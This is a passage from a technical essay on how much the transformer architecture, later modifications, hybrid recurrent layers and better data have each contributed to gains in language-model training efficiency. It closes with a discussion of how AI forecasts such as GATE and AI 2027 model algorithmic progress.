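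The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, about 4.3 on the fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77-fold for 2017 levels of compute. For 2023 levels, they extrapolated a 352-fold gain from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer sized by the rules of 2020.

### One multiplier, calculated in two ways

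The fitted curves make it possible to recalculate such numbers. Take the LSTM and the modern transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. If the LSTM has this budget, its reducible loss is

39.7 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.067) ≈ 1.31

The transformer reaches the same loss when 86.2 × C^(−0.093) = 1.31, which gives C ≈ 3.6 × 10^19. The LSTM therefore needs about 365 times as much compute as the transformer to reach that loss.

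If the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations goes to the transformer instead, its reducible loss is about 0.76, and the LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 operations to match it. The gain is about 3,600, ten times as large as before, although the curves and the starting budget are the same.

The answers differ because they are calculated at different losses. The first calculation estimates how little compute a transformer would need to match a 2023-sized LSTM, which has a total loss of 3.2. The second estimates how much compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023-sized transformer, which has a loss of 2.7. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so the gap in compute is wider at the lower loss. If the exponents were equal, both calculations would give the same number.

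The same calculation at three budgets gives these approximate gains over the LSTM:

| Budget (operations) | 2017-style, LSTM's budget fixed | 2017-style, transformer's budget fixed | Modern, LSTM's budget fixed | Modern, transformer's budget fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^19 | 40 | 130 | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 230 | 1,400 | 365 | 3,600 |

These figures use the published exponents, which are rounded to three decimals, so they can differ somewhat from results based on the exact fits.

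Gundlach and colleagues define C as the budget of the older method, which would make the 2017-style transformer's gain about 230 at the 2023 budget. But their published figures fit the other reading, in which C is the newer method's budget. They divide the gain into two steps, of 352 and 3.7, which multiply to about 1,300, close to the 1,400 in the table. It is reasonable to ask how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a 2023 model, but the answer is about six times larger than the one from their stated definition, which is also defensible.

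The choice of baseline can also create or remove an apparent trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same methods. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because the models get bigger, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The step of 3.7 comes from a change in training practice. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Researchers call this the Chinchilla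 rule, after the model in that study.

For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. According to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, following the Chinchilla rule reaches the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. Ho and colleagues calculated a similar gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their time.

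This gain also depends on scale. The two rules recommend the same model at about 6 × 10^18 operations and increasingly different models above that. At 2 × 10^23 operations, the formula gives a gain of about 9. Gundlach and colleagues derived the gain from the formula and didn't train any models to test it.

Their full account of progress up to 2023 is:

| Step | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
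|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first row understates the architecture's gain in one respect, because the LSTM uses the best division of compute found in the experiments while the transformer uses Kaplan's poorer rule, which gives a worse choice of size. The second row corrects that choice. With a good division for both models, the gain from replacing the LSTM is the product of the two rows' gains, a factor of about 1,300.

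The total of 3,360 is within a factor of about 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data and tokenizers may explain the rest. At small scale, the total is only about 76, which is the measured gain of 7.9 multiplied by other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts layers (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6). A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward networks but uses only a few for each token.

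The 22,000 figure is itself in doubt, so the near agreement with it is weak confirmation. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that studies of published models can fail to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger scale. These studies calculate the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by the benefit of more data. If developers' choices of data and algorithms are related, the studies can underestimate the benefit of data and therefore overestimate the rate. Controlled experiments, which keep the algorithm fixed, show a larger benefit of data. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the rate is overstated about ninefold.

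That correction is probably too strong to apply to the whole trend. Cutting the growth rate to a ninth would shrink a factor of 22,000 to about 3, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues measured directly at small scale. But a smaller correction in the same direction would still make 22,000 a poor target, so the case for a growing gain should rest on the training experiments.

### What the later components added

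Gundlach and colleagues also removed later improvements one at a time from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm after each sub-layer to RMSNorm before it | 1.87 |
| Gradient descent with momentum to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal positions to rotary embeddings | 1.44 |
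| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm, both before the sub-layer | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules to the cosine schedule | less than 1.05 |

The 2017 transformer already used Adam, so the optimizer row is not really a post-2017 change, and Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW. The largest gain came from moving the normalization, which fits the evidence that models with the 2017 placement were hard to train. The gain from rotary embeddings may depend on sequence length, and 128 tokens is very short by current standards. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated this gain at 1.7.

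The combined gain is smaller than the product of these individual gains. For the four changes that separate the 2017-style transformer from the modern one, the product is 3.55, but the two fitted curves give a combined gain of only 1.33. Including the replacement of the LSTM raises the product to 21.7 and the measured gain to 7.9.

Removal experiments are prone to this kind of double counting. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a single part to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

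The size of the effect depends on the method, however. When the gains are read off individual training runs instead of the fitted curves, the four changes together give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55, and the total gain over the LSTM is 5.9. The interactions are probably real, but the figure of 1.33 is too uncertain to show that most of the separate gains disappear when the changes are combined.

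The experiments also don't show how each component behaves at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed the components one by one at a single size and ran the full range of sizes only with all four reverted together. They infer from the nearly equal exponents that no single component depends much on scale. This is reasonable, though two opposite effects could cancel out.

### How far the curves can be trusted

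The stated uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, so fitting noise doesn't explain the difference between 0.067 and 0.089. Changing the assumed irreducible loss from 1.9 to anything between 1.6 and 2.2 also has little effect. The larger risks are how far the fits are extrapolated and how well the LSTM represents other LSTMs.

The largest LSTM runs used on the order of 10^17 operations, judging by their size and the 40 tokens of text per parameter. Estimating the gain at 2023 scale, with the transformer's budget fixed, requires extending the transformer's curve by about five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by more than eight. Larger studies support the assumption that the transformer's power law continues, and Kaplan and colleagues observed it over more than seven orders of magnitude. There is no comparable evidence for the LSTM's curve. It could flatten, which would make the true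 gain even larger, or steepen with better training methods.

Small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimated gain when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that version exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the predicted losses at sizes they had measured. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure of 3,360. A range of hundreds to tens of thousands seems safer than a single number.

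The short sequences are a smaller concern. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced several essential results on language model scaling using two-layer transformers with 100 tokens of context, so power laws in such a setting have appeared in more than one experiment. The gap between the architectures may still change with longer texts. LSTMs fell behind on later tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so using 128 tokens probably understates the transformer's advantage.

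Better tuning of the LSTM could shrink the transformer's measured advantage. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good LSTM learning rates at 11 widths, and they removed dropout from Melis and colleagues' recipe because dropout raised a small model's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they cut off the LSTM's error signal after 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from links across all 128. They also acknowledge that researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, and that an LSTM might scale better after a similar effort. Given how much careful tuning has helped LSTMs before, some improvement seems likely.

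Published results for existing models can't easily show whether the transformer's compute advantage grows with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, had too few starting models across different amounts of compute to study the effect of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the work of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive proof that progress has favored large scales. Their result isn't conclusive, because it depends mainly on one LSTM design, but progress probably has favored large scales.

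### Which part changes the exponent

The LSTM in these experiments differs from the transformers in much more than recurrence. It has one layer, with no stack of residual connections and no feed-forward layers. The transformers have one layer for every 16 entries in their vectors, so the widest, with 256 entries, should have 16 layers.

The largest LSTM has vectors of 384 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its embedding table has 19.3 million parameters. The LSTM layer has about 1.2 million, or 6% of the total, whereas more than half of the largest transformer's parameters are in its layers. Most of the LSTM's computation therefore goes into turning its state into probabilities for the next token, and very little goes into processing the text. An LSTM layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width, so the layer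 would do most of the computation in a very wide LSTM. This is another reason to distrust the extrapolated curve.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than the single-layer model at every size and had a lower exponent. This is evidence that depth alone would not close the gap. But the translation experiments had already shown that recurrent models benefit from feed-forward layers and residual connections around the LSTM layers, and adding an ordinary second layer doesn't test that combination.

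The translation results also suggest a much smaller advantage for self-attention. RNMT+, a strong 2018 LSTM translator, matched the big transformer with no more arithmetic, at roughly 10^19 operations. The curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply a 40- to 130-fold gain for a 2017-style transformer at that scale. The task explains part of the difference, since RNMT+ could consult a short source sentence at every step. But RNMT+ also had 14 LSTM layers, residual connections and layer normalization. Plausibly, much of the transformer's gain over a single-layer LSTM comes from its deep stack and would remain if LSTMs replaced its self-attention layers.

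Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, provide independent evidence that the exponents differ. They trained both architectures on speech and found exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the curves implied that transformers would eventually overtake them. The relative difference between the exponents was smaller than for text. If the transformer's compute grows a thousandfold, the speech exponents imply that its compute advantage grows by a factor of about 3.5, compared with almost ten for the LSTM and 2017-style transformer of Gundlach and colleagues.

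*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) varied the amount of training data for translation models and compared an ordinary transformer with a decoder-only one and a hybrid of transformer and LSTM. The exponents describing how loss falls with data were nearly the same, so a slightly worse architecture could catch up by training on a fixed proportion of extra data. The paper measures scaling with data rather than compute, and a hybrid that keeps part of the transformer is a much milder change than a pure LSTM, so its results don't directly contradict the other two studies. They suggest that replacing some of a transformer's parts with LSTM layers need not change how the model scales.

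The results are evidence that a transformer's compute advantage over a simple LSTM grows with scale, but they don't show that self-attention causes the change in the exponent. A better test, which Gundlach and colleagues did not run, would repeat the translation ladder at several sizes. It would start from a plain LSTM language model and add residual connections, normalization, feed-forward layers and greater depth before replacing the LSTM layers with self-attention. If the exponent rose to about 0.089 before that last step, the growing advantage would come mostly from parts that recurrent models can also use, whereas if it stayed near 0.067 until then, the advantage would come from self-attention.

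## How much self-attention later models need and what other changes have added

Since 2017, researchers have replaced self-attention with many other ways of passing information between positions, usually keeping most of the rest of the transformer. When a substitute does nearly as well, the other parts account for more of the transformer's performance. The substitutes have done worse mainly at looking up something mentioned earlier in the text, and adding back a few attention layers usually restores most of this ability.

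### Mixing words without comparing them

Self-attention computes its weights by comparing words with one another. *Synthesizer* (2020) tested how much this comparison matters. In its dense version, a small network predicts a position's weights from that position's own vector, so "bank" can't check whether "river" is in the sentence. In its random version, each head learns one table of weights and uses it for every sentence. Position 5 might always give a third of its weight to position 4, whatever the words are. The results were:

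| Source of the weights | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU | Language modeling perplexity | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing words (transformer) | 27.67 | 41.57 | 38.21 | 83.5 |
| Each word alone (dense) | 27.43 | 41.39 | 40.88 | 72.0 |
| One learned table per head (random) | 27.27 | 41.12 | 40.60 | 75.1 |
| One untrained table per head | 23.89 | 38.31 | 50.52 | not tested |

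In translation, using the learned table lowered the score by less than half a BLEU point, probably in part because the decoder could still look up source words through cross-attention. The loss was much larger on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, many of which involve comparing two sentences. The model with the learned table was 91.2% accurate at judging the sentiment of a single sentence, compared with 92.2% for the transformer. On one test of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it was 59.2% accurate, compared with 76.9% for the transformer.

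Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, replaced self-attention in BERT with a Fourier transform. This is a fixed formula with no learned weights, which makes each output a sum of all the inputs multiplied by set wave patterns. They also tried several other replacements, with these average GLUE scores for the smaller model size:

| What passes information between positions | GLUE score |
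|---|---|
| Self-attention in every layer (BERT) | 83.3 |
| Fourier transform, with self-attention in two layers | 80.6 |
| Learned fixed weights | 77.0 |
| Fourier transform | 76.7 |
| Random fixed weights | 56.6 |
| Nothing | 49.3 |

The last score leaves out one task on which the model failed. Adding mixing by a fixed formula closes about four fifths of the gap between the bottom row and BERT. Self-attention accounts for the remaining 6.6 points, and restoring it in only two layers recovered 3.9 of them. At the larger size, the Fourier model was only 2.8 points behind BERT. It also trained faster, by 80% on GPUs at the smaller size.

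In image recognition, self-attention seems even easier to replace. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) alternated feed-forward networks applied within each image patch with others applied across patches. It got competitive accuracy without attention or ordinary convolutions.

The same design did poorly on text. When Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, trained it to fill in missing words, its perplexity was 5.34, against 4.26 for a transformer of similar size. Their own design, gMLP, came much closer. It multiplies part of each position's vector, entry by entry, by a weighted sum over all positions, with weights that stay the same for every text. They compared it with transformers at four sizes:

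| Approximate parameters | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, gMLP | Sentence pairs, transformer | Sentence pairs, gMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 4.91 | 5.25 | 81.5% | 77.7% |
| 105 million | 4.26 | 4.35 | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| 190 million | 3.83 | 3.79 | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| 360 million | 3.47 | 3.43 | 86.3% | 84.6% |

The sentence-pair columns give accuracy at deciding how one sentence relates to another. The larger gMLPs predicted missing words slightly better than the transformers but did worse at comparing sentences. This gap shrank as the models grew. With a single added attention head of at most 128 entries, gMLPs beat the transformers on every language task Liu and colleagues tried.

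These experiments suggest that a deep stack of feed-forward layers with residual connections can do a lot even when information is mixed only crudely between tokens. They are weaker evidence about current language models, because BERT-style models read a complete short text at once. A language model that writes a long answer has to find information in text it has never seen, and fixed mixing weights are poorly suited to that.

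### Associative recall

Associative recall means retrieving an earlier item when a cue for it appears again. Take the sequence

K 7 R 2 M 5 R

The natural next item is 2, because 2 followed R before. If someone made up these pairs for this text, the answer isn't in the training data, so the model must find it in the sequence. A model needs the same skill in ordinary text to predict a rare surname the second time it follows a first name.

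Two attention layers are enough to retrieve the 2 that followed R. In the first layer, each item attends to the one before it, so the vector for 2 records that R came before it. In the second, the query from the last R matches that record and retrieves the value 2. The distance doesn't matter. A convolution with fixed weights has more trouble, because the answer is three places back in this text but might be 40 places back in the next. A recurrent network must store the link between R and 2 in its state, along with every other link that might be needed, before the input shows which one is needed.

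Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how much this matters in real text. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the other parts close to a modern transformer and changing only how positions exchange information. They then separated out the tokens that probably require recall. These complete a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the same text but was rare in training. For models with about 360 million parameters, the perplexities were:

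| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

H3 and Hyena use long convolutions with gates, and RWKV is a recurrent network that can be written in the same form. Arora and colleagues attributed 82% of the average gap to recall tokens, which made up only 6.4% of the text. RWKV was slightly better than self-attention on the other tokens. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on recall tokens than a Hyena model 20 times its size, with a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43.

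The 82% is approximate. For the Hyena model in the table, applying the paper's formula to the published perplexities gives about 65%, but the paper lists 98%. The rule for identifying recall tokens also misses cues repeated in different words. Even so, the pattern is clear enough to conclude that recall probably explains most of the gap for these models.

Earlier tests were too easy to reveal the problem, with one lookup per text and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 items. Arora and colleagues showed that when a text needs many lookups, the gated convolutions need wider vectors as the text gets longer, while self-attention doesn't. They then added an input-dependent operation to fewer than 10% of a convolutional model's layers, and the model beat the transformer. This test favored the modified model because they gave the operation the positions of repeated word pairs, which they had also used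 to identify the recall tokens. Prototypes that had to learn these positions also closed the gap.

### Recurrent networks with a transformer's other parts

The best-known recurrent language models of recent years are Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. Each carries a fixed-size state from token to token, so the memory it needs to generate text doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Mamba and the main form of xLSTM also compute their gates from the input alone, as the QRNN did, so they can train on all positions in parallel.

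These three models keep much of the transformer, including residual connections and normalization in a deep stack. RWKV and the larger xLSTM models alternate recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, while Mamba combines the two in one block. Domhan's best LSTM translation model had the same overall arrangement in 2018.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of network with transformers over a much wider range than any earlier study of LSTMs. The comparison covered 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers modeled on Meta's Llama 2, all trained for the study. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and took between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations to train, mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget in this range.

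The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less arithmetic, rather than from making better use of each parameter. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss, but an xLSTM could be larger for the same compute. In a transformer layer with vectors of 4,096 entries, comparing and averaging 8,192 positions adds about a third to the other multiplications, or a sixth if the software skips the positions hidden by the mask. Shorter texts add less, so the xLSTM's advantage should be smaller for them.

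In the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, a single-layer LSTM falls further behind the transformer as compute grows. Recurrence in general can't be the cause, because the xLSTM, a deep recurrent network with feed-forward layers, showed no such decline even at budgets more than 100,000 times larger than those of their LSTMs. But the xLSTM has both the transformer's deep stack and a matrix state that it updates much like fast weights, and an old LSTM has neither. We can't tell from this comparison which difference matters more.

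There are also reasons to be cautious about the lead itself. Several of the researchers, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, work for the company that develops xLSTM. Both architectures used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model. The study also measured only loss, which can hide weak recall because few tokens depend on recall.

### Models that mix both kinds of layer

Many recent developers have kept some attention layers and replaced the rest with recurrent ones. Most of the newer hybrids improve on the fast-weight update with the delta rule, which corrects the state instead of only adding to it. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the version called Kimi Delta Attention, which in slightly simplified notation is

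W_t = W_{t−1} D_t + β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

D_t fades old content at a separate rate for each entry of the key. The bracketed term is the new value minus what the state already returns for that key, and β_t sets the size of this correction.

The earlier example of linear attention stored the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 9 under (0.6, 0.8). Plain addition then returned 10.4 for the first key and 12 for the second. With the delta rule, no fading and β = 1, the state returns 3 for the second key before the update, so the update adds only the missing 6. Afterwards the state returns exactly 9 for the second key, but it returns 8.6 instead of 5 for the first because the keys overlap. Attention layers avoid this distortion by storing every key and value separately.

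The most common ratio is three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Moonshot AI uses it in Kimi Linear and in its much larger successor, Kimi K3. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same ratio in three Qwen3.5 models, which have 10 full attention layers out of 40, 12 out of 48 and 15 out of 60. Those models and the earlier Qwen3-Next use Gated DeltaNet, which fades a head's whole state at one rate. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H has fewer attention layers, placed at partly irregular intervals, and Zamba2 reuses the same attention weights at several points in the stack.

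The ratio is a compromise between recall and memory. At three to one, the key-value cache is a quarter of its full size, since only every fourth layer needs one. Seven to one would halve the cache again, but would leave half as many layers that can look up exact text. Developers choose the ratio by experiment, and the variety of designs suggests that no ratio is best for every model. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes another compromise, used in some models, in which the attention layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The cache then stops growing, but exact lookup is limited to the window.

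*Kimi Linear* (2025) compares a full-attention model with two hybrids that mix full-attention and recurrent layers, in what it describes as a fair comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the full-attention model scored 47.2, the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 47.9, and the hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention 51.0. Most of the 3.8-point gain therefore came from the better recurrent layer, and little came from mixing the two kinds of layer.

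A second developer found a similar effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5 points. Both companies were testing designs for their own models, but AliceAI's developers had less reason than Moonshot AI to favor Kimi Delta Attention, which is Moonshot's design.

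Higher quality and faster inference are separate advantages that appear at different text lengths. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* documentation, the hybrid ran at about the same speed as full attention on the MMLU-Pro test, which used 4,000 tokens of context. It was about four times as fast at 128,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it produced each new token 6.3 times as fast. This speed would make hybrids attractive for long texts even if their quality were no better than that of transformers.

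All of these hybrids keep some attention. Along with the BERT experiments and the recall results, they suggest that a language model benefits a great deal from having some attention layers, and that adding attention to the remaining layers helps much less.

### Few modifications transfer

Researchers have proposed many smaller changes to the transformer as well. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 of them at Google in one codebase. Their baseline already normalized before each sub-layer and used relative positions. They kept the training settings fixed and held either the parameters or the operations roughly constant. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. A selection shows the range:

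| Model | Parameters | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 million | 1.838 |
| Switch Transformer (one expert per token) | 1,100 million | 1.758 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 million | 1.785 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layers | 223 million | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm | 223 million | 1.821 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 217 million | 1.863 |
| Random Synthesizer | 254 million | 2.009 |
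| Dynamic convolution | 257 million | 2.047 |
| Universal Transformer (one layer applied repeatedly) | 84 million | 2.053 |

Most of the changes that helped were small, added parameters or computation, or came from people who had used the same codebase as Narang and colleagues. One explanation is that the 2017 design was already close to the best of its kind. Narang and colleagues favored another explanation, that many published gains depend on details of the implementation in which they were first reported.

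Fixed settings also favor the baseline, because researchers had tuned them for ordinary transformers. Narang and colleagues tested this with 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Tuning closed about 60% of the gap but didn't reverse the ranking, so the study probably understates the benefit of some changes.

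Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), testing 19 newer changes on a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They compared average accuracy on 12 tasks and trained the baseline three times to measure how much results varied between runs. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. After correction for the number of tests, only two gains remained statistically significant, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points. The model with the 0.7-point gain failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

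One of the failures was Attention Residuals, which lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. It lowered accuracy by 6 points in this study, yet Moonshot AI built it into Kimi K3. Zhao and colleagues tested only one variant and didn't tune for individual methods, so a change that did badly in their shared setup could still help a team that adapts everything else to it.

The study also found that loss can be a poor guide to ability when attention changes. Replacing the softmax with a function that scores each position independently raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. The xLSTM comparison measured only loss, so it also needs to be checked on tasks. Zhao and colleagues didn't test recurrent layers or linear attention, so their result isn't evidence against the hybrids.

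### More parameters and better data

Mixture-of-experts layers are probably the most important change to the feed-forward part since 2017. In Narang and colleagues' study, the Switch Transformer had the lowest loss of any model, with about five times as many parameters as the baseline but only 5% more operations per example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on other work, that these layers cut compute by a factor of two. The layers aren't specific to transformers, since Shazeer and others had already placed them between LSTM layers in early 2017.

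Using only a few experts for each token saves compute, but all the experts still take up memory. Lecture slides titled *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) argue that the amount of training text should grow with the total number of parameters, not just the number active for each token.

Better training text may have added more than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on these combinations with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, the newer text helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

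The two factors multiply to about 44, but Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57-fold per year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding separate effects for model and data explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains seem to overlap considerably. If the joint gain is 15, the recipes add a factor of only about 1.3 when counted after the data, and the data adds about 4 when counted after the recipes. Data contributes more in either order, but the ratio of 3.2 between the separate gains isn't a reliable measure of their relative contributions.

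GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this comparison doesn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Its factor of 3.7 covers later changes such as rotary embeddings, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, along with better optimizers and schedules. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from a similar list of changes separately, and multiplying them gives a close figure of 3.55, although the gains were smaller when measured together. Both studies suggest that changes to the transformer after 2017 saved little compute at small scale.

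Patel and Han acknowledge that the balance could be different in large models. Small models have little capacity and gain a lot from careful filtering, while developers of large models need so much text that they can't discard most of it. Many architectural changes mainly keep large training runs stable or make long texts practical to process, and a small experiment doesn't measure those benefits. The choice of test also matters, because the ten tasks resemble the educational web text that recent filters select. A reader replied that perplexity would have been a better measure, but loss on one fixed text favors whichever collection resembles that text.

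This also makes the result hard to combine with Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, which uses loss, because better data can raise test scores without lowering the loss on a given text by much. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, but it also reported signs that the balance was shifting, such as DeepSeek's latent attention and a new optimizer called Muon.

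### What companies have not disclosed

Most of the evidence about large hybrids comes from companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few architectural details of their leading models. Outsiders generally don't know how many layers in these models use full attention, whether any layers are recurrent, how many experts the models have or what text they were trained on. Outsiders therefore can't assume that all of these models are close to the 2017 design, or that all of them are hybrids.

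Even when a model's design is published, it isn't always possible to tell how much each change contributed. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot AI said that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. The company attributed this to the combined effect of Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes.

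## What the attribution implies for forecasts of very capable AI

Most forecasts of very capable AI don't explicitly predict changes in architecture. They treat better algorithms as reducing the compute needed and extend the past rate of reduction, so a change as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers enters only as part of an average. The transformer's history gives some support to the assumption that useful changes will keep coming, but much less to the assumption that they would come at the same rate if compute stopped growing.

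### How forecasts treat architecture

One family of forecasts starts from the computing power of the human brain. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces the method to researchers such as Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In the 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain. Cotra also estimated how much algorithms would improve and converted that into an equivalent increase in training compute. The report's median date for AGI was 2050.

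The converted quantity is called effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the compute for the same result, 10^25 operations with that method count as 3 × 10^25. The post acknowledges that this is oversimplified, because it assumes that the curves of the old and new methods are parallel. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the curves of LSTMs and transformers are not parallel.

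Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), builds on the same quantity. It describes software efficiency S, the number of effective operations that one actual operation is worth, with the equation

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · R^λ

Here R is spending on software research, λ sets how strongly growth responds to that spending, and θ is a constant. If φ is positive, ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. With φ = 0.5 and constant spending, for example, growth halves each time S quadruples. Efficiency rises smoothly as long as spending continues, and the equation has no term for a single large invention. A second part of the model converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can automate.

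*GATE* lists its single index of efficiency as a limitation. A new architecture might make new tasks possible while saving little compute on the old ones, and the index would not capture that. The model also does not account for differences in gains between small and large scales.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and counts "paradigm shifts" among them. To predict when AI will outperform the best human programmers, the project extended a trend in the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forecast starts at 30 minutes with a doubling time of four months, and each doubling is 15% easier than the last. If that means each doubling takes 15% less time, the 12 doublings from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours take about 23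 months instead of 48. The calculation requires a steady supply of improvements, but they can come from architecture, data or training.

The story does include an architectural change. In March 2027, with the help of thousands of AI researchers, the fictional company OpenBrain develops "neuralese recurrence", which feeds a model's internal vectors back into its early layers. A current language model can carry out only as many sequential steps as it has layers before it must write a token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits. The internal vectors hold thousands of numbers, so the model could pass on over 1,000 times as much information.

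This would bring back the problem the transformer solved. Training could no longer handle all positions at once, because the vector to feed back doesn't exist until the model has processed the previous token. The AI Futures Project guessed that leading companies had not adopted the idea for this reason, and expected research to make such training more efficient by April 2027. It also said the idea might not be adopted, in which case something with a similar function might take its place, or the models might go on reasoning in readable English.

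The project's later forecasts depend even less on a particular design. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, one of which starts from coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programming. The update also estimates that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

### Two separate assumptions

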